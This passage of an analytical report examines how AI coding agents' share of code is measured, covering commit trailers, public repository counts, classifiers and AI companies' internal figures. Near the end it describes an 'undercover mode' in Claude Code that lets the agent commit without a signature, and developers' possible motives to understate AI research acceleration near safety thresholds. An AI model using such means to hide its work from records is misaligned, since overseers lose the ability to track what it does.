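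Merging can also remove marks. Programmers usually propose a set of commits as a *pull request*, a page where maintainers discuss the changes before accepting them. Many projects then *squash* the set into one new commit, which may not keep the agent's name. This is why OpenAI's agent Codex is almost invisible in commits. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, but a separate dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. They found hundreds of thousands of commits by Claude Code, which has only 5,137 pull requests in the other dataset. Which of the two agents appears more active therefore depends on whether an analyst counts commits or pull requests.

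Agents that open pull requests can be recognised by their account, by a label, or by the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code) they worked on. Such a pull request proves that an agent submitted something, but not that anybody accepted it or that the agent wrote every commit, since people often add corrections before and after the merge.

Instruction files are the weakest evidence. Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with instructions for agents on how to build and test the code. The file shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent, but not which commits, if any, an agent wrote. Several tools read AGENTS.md, so its presence doesn't identify the tool. Developers may also keep these files on their own computers and tell Git to ignore them, so a missing file doesn't rule out the use of agents.

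Tools that complete a line as the programmer types usually leave no trace. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, call it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used them. One option in Visual Studio Code's new setting does add a trailer for such completions, but it was not the default at launch (*The Invisible Agent Problem*). Some coding agents are just as hard to detect. Amplifying, which runs a daily index of agents, can detect only 22 of the 34 it tracks, because the other 12 work under the developer's name and leave no public trace (Amplifying's *Methodology*).

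### The main counts

The lowest figure comes from *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* by RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm. RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits made to 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026. It counted a commit if its author was an autonomous agent or a co-author trailer named an AI tool. Only dozens qualified, and almost half of the projects had none. RedMonk presents the result as a minimum.

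Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who studies open-source packages, ran a wider scan covering the same six months. He searched 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most, looking for RedMonk's two marks as well as "Assisted-by" trailers and tool-specific lines. He found marks in 4.13 per cent of commits.

Counts across all of GitHub are slightly higher. In the week of 16 March 2026, Claude Code's marks appeared on 2.6 million of 57.8 million public commits, or 4.5 per cent, up from 0.7 per cent in late September (Conffab, *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits*, 2026). Marks from all AI tools together appeared on roughly 5 per cent. Khosravani and Mockus give 6.7 per cent for the same month, but their percentage covers only projects where at least one commit had an AI mark. *The Invisible Agent Problem* repeats the number without mentioning that restriction,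 which makes it look like a share of all code.

The largest shares come from counting projects instead of commits. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for marks of more than 60 agents and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent had adopted one by 21 February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in April on 12,794 projects started after August 2025, and put adoption at an estimated 72 to 76 per cent. The newest figure is from the December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which found marks on 17.8 per cent of 1,990 recent pull requests.

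| Count | Period | What was counted | Marked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | January to June 2026 | Commits in 15 widely used projects | Under 1% |
| Nesbitt | January to June 2026 | Commits in 5,682 critical repositories | 4.13% |
| Conffab | One week in March 2026 | All public GitHub commits | About 5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | March 2026 | Commits in projects with at least one AI mark | 6.7% |
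| Amplifying | Late November 2026 | Recent public pull requests | 17.8% |
| Robbes and colleagues | January 2025 to February 2026 | Established projects | 22–29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | January 2025 to April 2026 | Projects started after August 2025 | 72–76% |

Most of the gap between the figures at the top and bottom of this table comes from whether they count projects or commits. A project counts as an adopter if it has even one marked commit. In Nesbitt's data for the year to 29 July 2026, 2.93 per cent of commits were marked, but 19 per cent of active repositories (687 of 3,533) had at least one marked commit. His results and those of Robbes and colleagues therefore nearly agree, although one headline figure is several times the other.

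The range of 22 to 29 per cent also depends on an assumption. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files, or instructions to Git to ignore them, in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but did have marked commits or pull requests. Together these make up 22 per cent. Only 61 per cent of the projects with files also had marked commits. The upper figure assumes that the same fraction of adopters without files can be identified from commits, so the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220 (12,951/0.6103) and the total rises to 29 per cent. Nobody can check this assumption. Developers who keep instruction files out of sight may also turn trailers off, in which case the true share is higher still. On the other hand, some of the files may be left over from brief experiments.

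The figure of 72 to 76 per cent for new projects needs more caution. Robbes and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. A project only a few months old is more likely to reach that size if an agent writes much of it, so the sample probably over-represents projects that use agents, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Changing one choice at a time

Nesbitt also ran his scan on RedMonk's 15 projects, which lets readers separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the marks. The table shows the marked share of commits for each combination in the first half of 2026.

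| | RedMonk's two marks | All four kinds of mark |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| 5,682 critical repositories | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Looking for more marks adds about half a percentage point in either sample. Moving to the wider sample adds about three points, whichever marks the analyst looks for. Most of the difference between "under 1 per cent" and "4 per cent" therefore comes from which projects were sampled. But the extra marks nearly double the number of hits in RedMonk's 15 projects, from 94 to 182. In go-git, a library for working with Git, they raise it from 12 to 269 out of 731 commits.

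A third choice is whether to count merge commits, which Git often creates when branches are merged and which contain no new work. RedMonk's two marks appear on 0.40 per cent of commits in the 15 projects when merge commits are counted, and on 0.54 per cent when they are not. Projects that squash their pull requests don't create merge commits, so counting them makes projects that don't squash look less reliant on AI by comparison.

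RedMonk chose its sample by the number of contributors and favoured projects written in C, an old language common in operating systems and other low-level software. Nesbitt's sample includes many smaller, newer and company-run repositories. The language may not explain RedMonk's low result, because C projects do not always have low rates. In October 2026, 27.4 per cent of pull requests in C repositories had an agent's mark, according to Amplifying. That figure is weak evidence for the rate in the first half of the year, though, because the monthly number of marked pull requests in C had almost quadrupled since August.

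In Nesbitt's data, the marked share rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. Almost all of the increase came from commits in which a human declared an AI tool's help, whose share went from 0.08 to 4.92 per cent. Commits by autonomous agents under their own names rose from 0.40 per cent to a peak of 1.33 per cent, then fell to 0.41 per cent.

Most of the jump in early 2026 came from Claude Code's co-author trailer, which appeared on 97 commits in December 2025 and 2,037 in March 2026. The number of repositories with it grew from 39 to 190. Over the same months, Cursor's trailers went from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. If programmers had simply become more willing to disclose AI use, the trailers of all three tools should have risen. Anthropic released two new models in February, so a real increase in the use of Claude Code is the more natural explanation.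 Overall AI use may have grown less, because a programmer who switched to Claude Code from a tool without trailers would have raised the marked share without using AI more.

A few projects also account for much of the total, so one company's decision to try out an agent can look like a trend in a whole field. Ten repositories produced 41 per cent of the marked commits over the year, and a hundred produced 85 per cent. NuGet, the package collection for Microsoft's .NET software, had one of the highest rates, 6.84 per cent. But 96 per cent of its marked commits came from repositories that belong to Microsoft or its projects, and without those the rate was 0.88 per cent.

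### Trackers that cover all of GitHub

A tracker such as Amplifying's avoids the problem of choosing projects, and its counts are only days out of date. But it relies on GitHub's search function, because nobody can download every repository each day. Amplifying warns that its counts of trailers can swing by 30 to 40 per cent from one measurement to the next. Some swings are larger. For about the same week in late October 2026, Amplifying's November edition gave 3 million Claude Code commits and its *Agent Trends* page gave 11.5 million.

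The tracker's counts of agents that use their own accounts are supposed to be exact, but they can also be wrong. In the last full week of October, the Copilot agent opened 12,025 pull requests and Jules, Google's agent, opened 23,134. Four weeks later, the tracker showed 170 for Copilot and 9 for Jules. Two products from different companies are unlikely to lose nearly all their users in the same month, so a change in the accounts or in the search seems more likely. Amplifying says Copilot's decline is real because the counts are exact, but they are exact only as long as the agent keeps the same account. The December edition still calls Jules a "quiet riser", so its text evidently wasn't updated to match the numbers.

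Amplifying counts 225.8 million "units" of agent output, but a unit is a pull request for Codex, a commit for Claude Code, and an automatic save after each prompt for Replit, a website for building software. Amplifying advises against using this total to rank agents. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* puts coding AI at 9 to 10 per cent of pull requests opened by bots. This figure excludes pull requests opened by humans, so it does not measure AI's share of programming.

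### Judging the code instead of the marks

Unmarked AI work might still show up in the code. In the new projects, Robbes and colleagues found that the typical commit without an AI mark added 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects. They consider it implausible that humans suddenly began to write so much more, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. They may well be right, but programmers also write longer additions when a project is new and there is little to edit, so the difference alone cannot show how many of the commits agents wrote.

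A *classifier*, a program trained on examples to tell two groups apart, could in principle find such commits one by one. In the most thorough recent test, Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, used the marks to label which recent ones came from five agents, and then removed the marks. They tested whether classifiers could recognise the agents' commits in repositories left out of the training data.

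The best classifier had an AUC of 0.859, which means that it scores a random agent commit higher than a random human commit 86 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. Agents made only 5.9 per cent of the commits, however, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, the false alarms outnumber the correct flags. Out of 100,000 commits, 5,900 would be by agents. The classifier would flag about 8,800 commits, of which about 2,900, or a third of them, would be by agents, and it would miss the other 3,000 agent commits.

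Some of those false alarms may be correct, since the "human" group consists of commits without a known mark and must include some unmarked AI work. Such cases can be hard to settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe one in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files, saying that it was probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and no marks showed who was right.

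The classifiers also learned little from the code. A version given only the commit messages did as well as one given both messages and code, because agents write longer messages than people do. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one 10. With the code alone, the AUC fell to 0.716. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size from the same repository, month and language, the AUC from code alone was 0.533 for Claude Code, barely better than chance. On a smaller sample, GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, did about as well as the specially trained classifiers, so a more capable model did not solve the problem.

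A classifier trained today may also miss an agent that becomes popular next year. One classifier based on vocabulary had an AUC of 0.524, barely better than chance, for Claude Code when its training data contained other agents but not Claude Code.

A classifier that is unreliable for single commits could still give a good estimate of the total, much as word counts do for papers. Let *r* be the share of agent commits that it flags, *f* the share of human commits that it flags by mistake, and *q* the share of all commits that it flags. Then the share made by agents is

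(*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

In the test above, *r* is 49.7 per cent, *f* about 6.3 per cent and *q* about 8.8 per cent, which gives the correct estimate of 5.9 per cent. But the estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If the analyst gets the same *q* when using the classifier on other projects, but does not know whether *f* there is 4 or 8 per cent, the estimate could be anything from 2 to 11 per cent. False-alarm rates do vary, because human commit messages and code changes have been getting longer too. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that classifiers can help choose which commits to review, but cannot replace marks.

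### Projects that require marks or ban AI code

Many projects now have rules on AI, partly because contributions have become so easy to generate (Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* surveys about 86 organisations and finds 72 formal policies. Most allow AI-assisted contributions under conditions that vary widely.

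According to All Things Open, several large projects, including the Linux distributions Fedora and Rocky Linux and the compiler project LLVM, have settled on the "Assisted-by" trailer that the Linux kernel asks for. Supporters of this wording argue that "Co-authored-by" treats the AI system as a legal person, while "Generated-by" overstates its part. "Assisted-by" also leaves the human as the author who certifies the right to submit the code.

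These rules should raise the recording rate, but analysts will benefit only if they search for the right trailer. A search for agent accounts and co-authors, such as RedMonk's, misses every commit that follows the kernel's convention. A search for "Assisted-by" returns some commits that don't credit an AI tool, because programmers also use the trailer to thank people. Nesbitt's first results included a trailer that named Daniel Stenberg, a human programmer, and he had to check that each trailer referred to an AI tool.

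Other projects ban AI code, as the Linux distribution Gentoo did in 2024. In a project with a ban, a count of zero is almost no evidence that contributors didn't use AI, since anyone who did has a reason to hide it. RedMonk reports that bans are most common among low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time to spare. A sample weighted towards C is likely to contain such projects, so bans as well as habits may have lowered RedMonk's count of commits.

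### Counts for AI research

For measuring AI R&D automation, the most useful number would be the share of commits marked as involving AI in repositories where people develop and train AI models. Nobody seems to have published it. The nearest evidence comes from the topic labels developers give their projects. Robbes and colleagues found that projects labelled "machine-learning" or "deep-learning" had adopted agents at about the average rate, 22 per cent. For projects with labels such as "llm" (large language model) or "openai", the rate was 35 per cent or more.

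Those projects did not have a larger share of marked commits, however. The median share was 6.7 per cent among all projects with at least one marked commit, and the same or slightly lower among those with the topics "llm" and "openai". Robbes and colleagues suggest that people who work on these topics understand agents better and are more likely to change the settings. If so, the recording rate is lowest in the field that matters most to forecasters, and a comparison between AI projects and others would understate the difference in agent use.

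The researchers also give adoption rates for some organisations that do AI research. By April 2026, instruction files appeared in 26 per cent of Nvidia's 107 older repositories, 24 per cent of the 49 from Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and 11 per cent of Google's 626. The rates for new repositories were about twice as high or more, but they are based on only 16, 6 and 9 repositories respectively. Most of Google's public code is also unrelated to AI research.

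Amplifying reports that 36 per cent of the agents' pull requests that it could classify were in AI and machine-learning repositories, and concludes that "AI is indeed building itself". Its data cannot support that conclusion. Amplifying takes an equal-sized sample from each agent, so Devin counts for as much as Claude Code, which opens more than a hundred times as many pull requests. It sorts repositories by their labels and descriptions, so a chatbot for a pizza shop falls in the same category as a method for training models. It also doesn't say what share of ordinary pull requests falls in that category, so readers can't tell whether agents' pull requests are any more likely to be in AI repositories.

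### How to make a defensible count

An analyst who wants a number that others can check and repeat could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the repositories first.** Write down the selection rule before searching for marks, and exclude copies of other projects. For AI research, read each project's description instead of trusting its labels. Follow renamed repositories by GitHub's permanent ID. Nesbitt found an old link that now leads to an unrelated blockchain project, which would have added 273 false hits.

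2. **List the marks and test them.** Search for agent accounts, both kinds of trailer and tool-specific lines, and have two people check a random sample by hand. Robbes and colleagues found 8 clear errors in about 400 commits this way. Note when each tool changed its default settings, so that a jump in the series can be compared with those dates.

3. **Leave out merge commits and look behind squashed ones.** Where a squashed commit has no mark, check the pull request it came from. If only the pull request has a mark, report the commit in a separate line, because a person may have written part of it.

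4. **Remove routine bots from both sides of the fraction.** Programs that update a project's dependencies made 7.4 per cent of the recent pull requests in Amplifying's December sample. They are not coding agents, and they are not human programmers either.

5. **Report several units and never add them together.** Give the share of commits, of merged pull requests and of active repositories. Lines of code can tell a different story again. In the projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human one 11. If averages differed by the same factor, 5 per cent of commits would contain about 13 per cent of the added lines.

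6. **Show how much depends on a few projects.** Give the result with and without the ten repositories that have the most marks. To calculate the margin of error, resample whole repositories, as Horikawa and colleagues do, because commits in the same project are not independent.

7. **Call the result a marked share.** Publish the list of matching commits with it, and present instruction files separately as evidence that a project has prepared for agents. Until somebody corrects it for the recording rate, it is only an approximate minimum for how often programmers used AI.

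## What AI companies report about their own code

AI companies build their leading systems in private repositories that only their own staff can search. Staff can also log uses of AI that leave no trace in a public project, such as the suggestions an editor makes while a programmer types. Several companies have published figures from these internal records, and many of the figures measure one of two quantities. The *AI-written share* is the share of accepted code that an AI system wrote. *Code output* is the amount of code merged per person per day, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

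The share of code written by AI and the amount of code an engineer produces can change independently. Suppose an engineer merges 100 lines a day, all typed by hand. If an agent takes over 75 of them, the AI-written share rises to 75 per cent and her output stays the same. If she keeps typing 100 lines and the agent adds 300, the share is again 75 per cent, but her output has quadrupled.

### Anthropic

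In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to.

According to a footnote, the 80 per cent is a share of the lines merged to production, the software that the company runs. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include some that ordinary programs, not people, wrote.

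If an engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times what the engineer used to merge. Engineers with agents are unlikely to type more than they did without them, and one employee said in an internal discussion that they had not written any code for about five months. Much of that 20 per cent is therefore probably generated code, or work by Claude that the tracking missed.

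The baseline for the eightfold increase is less clear. Anthropic's introduction compares engineers' output with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares it with 2024 and adds that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. The 2024 and 2021–2024 baselines are therefore equal, but one that includes 2025 is higher because output had started to climb. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts output at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If those multiples are relative to 2021–2024, output in the second quarter of 2026 was only about 6 to 7.4 times the quarterly average for 2021 to 2025, depending on how early in 2025 the climb began.

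Anthropic also applies the same multiple to engineers "on average" and to the "typical engineer". The average and typical figures can differ a lot if a few people run many agents at once.

The company's chart shows code per active contributor, and Kwa reports that active contributors include everyone who authored code in the previous twelve months. A salesperson who merged one small fix therefore lowers the average for a year. If more such people have started to code, the eightfold figure understates the increase among full-time engineers.

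Other biases make the figure too high, and they are probably larger. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. AI systems may also need more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83, which would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold, though he calls the estimate sketchy. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise since late 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

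Engineers also produce code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the four years do not count as time saved.

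In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its new model, Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully and programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, although Kwa attributes part of that result to inexperience with the tools.

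Other researchers doubt the poll more strongly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for credible measurements inside the companies, which it describes as difficult but feasible. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and the level of detail of its questions. The poll shows that researchers at Anthropic find the model very useful, but the 4x figure deserves little weight.

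### OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known figure measures working time rather than lines of code. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the ratio equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Agents run in parallel and can start other agents, whose time also counts. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours each reaches the average.

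Running time measures use. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much running time as one that solves the problem in eight hours, and a faster model could lower the figure while doing the same work. OpenAI has since repeated the figure in an essay about its business, in which it argues that more capable models make more kinds of work worth doing.

OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, so the humans in the comparison include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Their use of agents varies widely. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day and the top tenth more than $7,000. If use at Anthropic is similarly uneven, it matters whether "eight times" describes the mean engineer or the median one.

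OpenAI also reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work to see what researchers use agents for. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This fits the common view that people still choose the direction of research, but counting tokens biases the result towards that view. Deciding which experiment to run takes a few words, while writing the code for it takes thousands, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of it.

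OpenAI's figures on finished tasks are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that share leaves out the failed tasks. For example, if agents succeeded at 70 out of 100 such tasks and needed help with 40 of the 70, they finished only 30 of the 100 without help.

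Anthropic counts a session as a success only if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By this stricter rule, the agents in the example would score about 30 per cent instead of 70. Anthropic reports a success rate of 76 per cent for its staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates, because the companies differ in how they treat human help and how they sort tasks by difficulty.

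OpenAI warns that data on the amount of code is easy to collect but "hard to interpret", since nobody is sure how closely it tracks progress in research. It expects measures of task success to be more useful, though they are harder to develop and validate.

### Google

Google has published figures on AI-written code for longer than the other two companies. According to The Decoder, AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026, and human developers reviewed that code. Google does not appear to have said whether it counts lines, suggestions or whole changes. If it has counted the same way throughout, the rise is good evidence of growing use, though the level is hard to interpret. The series will become less useful from now on, because the share cannot pass 100 per cent however much more work agents do.

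Human review may also mean less as the amount of code grows. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck for shipping software has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Anthropic has had the same problem and now has Claude automatically review proposed changes before anyone merges them.

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's leading models, gave a more cautious account in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of those models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

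Both can be true, because an engineer who tells an agent what to change, rejects its first attempt and merges its second has directed the change, even though the agent wrote every line. The other 12 per cent is a better guide than the 75 per cent to how close AI is to doing research alone.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious the following month. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists build the next ones, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This need not contradict the October finding, since AI could do much of the work without the pace changing, for instance if the remaining problems have become harder. He may also have meant that the pace had picked up since October. A general remark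 in an interview is weaker evidence than a written assessment, so the October finding should carry more weight until the company publishes new data.

### How the definition changes the figure

Other large technology companies use different units. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta aimed for 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of that year. A change could presumably meet that description even if a person wrote most of it.

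The table compares what the companies have published about their definitions. An accepted suggestion is a piece of code that an editor proposes and the programmer keeps. Throwaway code means scripts and experiments that nobody merges.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Do accepted suggestions count? | Does test or throwaway code count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | All lines merged to production | Not stated | Throwaway code no; tests not stated |
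| Anthropic's leaders, 90% or more | Code written by Claude | All code, including scripts and experiments | Not stated | Throwaway code yes; tests not stated |
| Anthropic, 8 times | Merged lines, whoever or whatever wrote them | Active contributors, per day | Yes, once merged | Only if merged |
| Google, 75% | New code that AI generated and people reviewed | All new code | Not stated | Not stated |
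| Google DeepMind, 88% | Changes that a human steered or contributed to | All code changes | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 20–30% | Code written by AI | Code in some projects | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, 55% (target) | Agent-assisted changes | Code changes in certain groups | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 3.1 | Hours that agents ran, divided by eight | Human workdays in the research organisation | Not applicable | Yes, as running time |

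An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a company merges 200 changes totaling 100,000 lines in a month. Agents wrote 50,000 of the lines, programmers accepted 14,000 from an editor's AI suggestions and typed 16,000 themselves, and ordinary programs generated the other 20,000. Agents also wrote 80,000 lines of throwaway code. AI wrote at least one line in 190 of the 200 changes, and agents made 24 of the changes without human steering.

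| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that agents made without human steering | 24 / 200 | 12% |
| Agents' lines, out of all merged lines | 50,000 / 100,000 | 50% |
| Agents' lines and accepted suggestions, out of merged lines that people or AI wrote | 64,000 / 80,000 | 80% |
| The same, plus throwaway code | 144,000 / 160,000 | 90% |
| Changes with at least one AI-written line | 190 / 200 | 95% |

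All of these figures are correct, and a company could publish any of them as the share of its code that involves AI. The difference between Google's 75 per cent and Anthropic's 80 per cent is therefore not evidence that Anthropic relies more on AI. Changes in one company's figure over time are better evidence, provided the company has kept the same definition.

### An outside study of OpenAI's engineers

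Outsiders can check a small part of what AI companies report, because OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in a public repository. The research organisation Epoch AI used that repository to estimate how much the Codex engineers get done in a day, without counting lines of code or relying on labels that show where AI was used.

Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests that the project merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 500 accounts had contributed, and Epoch AI focused on 41 people who were official collaborators. It gave three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a description of each pull request and a sample of the code. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days when the contributors made the commits. It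 then added up each person's hours for each day.

A day with more than 24 estimated hours holds more work than anyone could do unaided, even without sleeping.

| Quarter | Days worked, all 41 people | Days with 12 hours or more | Days with 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
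| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's headline comparison is between 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 8 per cent a year later. The first figure comes from only two days out of 101, in the weeks after the project began. The later quarters are more convincing, because they contain far more days and the share rises from 1.0 to 8.2 per cent in half a year. Anthropic's code output also climbed fastest in that period. Even so, 75 per cent of the days in the last quarter contained less than 12 hours' worth of work.

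The hour estimates are rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Their rankings of changes by size were much more consistent, which makes the trend more reliable than the absolute number of hours. The dates add another error, because an engineer who works on something for a week but records all the commits on Friday will appear to have done a week's work in a day. Epoch AI had no independent record of working hours to correct this.

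Epoch AI warns that its estimates are an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built things differently, so they would not have spent 30 hours reproducing every such change. The study also has no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the rise.

The study supports the claim that engineers at one leading developer now produce much more on some days than they did in 2025. It cannot confirm OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, which covers a different group of people and measures running time. It also provides little evidence about the private code that trains new models, because Codex is a software product and the people who build a coding agent may use it more than their colleagues do.

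Checking that code takes inside access, which companies grant on their own terms. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. The team could publish its main conclusions freely, but METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster.

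## Incentives to hide or exaggerate AI's part, and how to correct the counts

Public records can misstate AI's part in research for many reasons, including Anthropic's wish to keep details from its competitors. Most people who create these records have something to gain or lose from what they write about AI. Some cases include proof that somebody changed the record, but others show only a plausible motive, which doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

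### Companies

A company that sells AI systems benefits from reporting that it uses them heavily. Customers are more likely to buy a coding agent that writes most of its maker's code, and investors may expect faster progress from a laboratory whose models help build their successors. A drug start-up that credits AI with its molecule may also find it easier to raise money.

Outside research, regulators have caught companies making false claims of this kind. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in penalties for misleading statements about their use of AI. There seems to be no comparable case against an AI developer over figures for its own code or research.

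Where safety rules apply, an AI developer can gain more from a low figure than from a high one. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once their models speed up AI research by a certain amount, so a company near such a threshold avoids cost and delay by concluding that it hasn't crossed it. A company that expects new regulation has a similar reason to play down how much of its research AI does. There is no public evidence that a developer has lowered a figure for either reason.

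An analyst can still use these incentives to decide how much to trust a figure. A high number in a product announcement and a low one in a safety report both suit the company that publishes them. A statement that goes against the company's interest deserves more weight. One example is Anthropic's remark that its eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic has also built a way to keep its AI out of public code records. In March 2026 it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). According to *Inside Claude Code*, the code included an "undercover mode" that lets the agent commit to public repositories without leaving a signature. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked* (2026) says the mode is for Anthropic's own employees and stops the agent from accidentally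 revealing internal information, so the motive seems to have been commercial secrecy. But a search for trailers would still miss these commits, and forecasters care most about work done at leading AI developers like Anthropic. The leak did not show how often employees used the mode.

### The makers of coding tools

A commit trailer that names an AI tool puts the product's name in a project's permanent history, where every later programmer can see it. The toolmaker gets this publicity free if the tool adds the trailer by default.

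Linux kernel programmers have objected to this. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the kernel's history had started to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He proposed that contributors write only "Assisted-by: LLM", and the kernel has since stopped requiring them to name the model. Analysts who search the kernel's history for product names will now miss commits that omit them.

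Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel maintainer, wrote in the same debate that some contributors might want to show off their model's name, but that companies he knew of refused to allow it. He wanted to keep some kind of tag so that he knows how to review a change, and said he did not care about statistics. Brauner thought most people outside the core group of contributors don't disclose their use of AI.

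Default settings have also produced false marks. In April 2026, a Microsoft product manager changed Visual Studio Code's setting for AI co-authors from "off" to "all", and a colleague merged the change without a release note or a notice to users, according to It's FOSS. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the editor then credited Copilot even on commits it had not helped with. In *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, from the telecommunications standards body 3GPP, a developer asks to have a false Copilot line removed from a commit. There is no evidence that Microsoft added the false marks for publicity.

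### Contributors to public code

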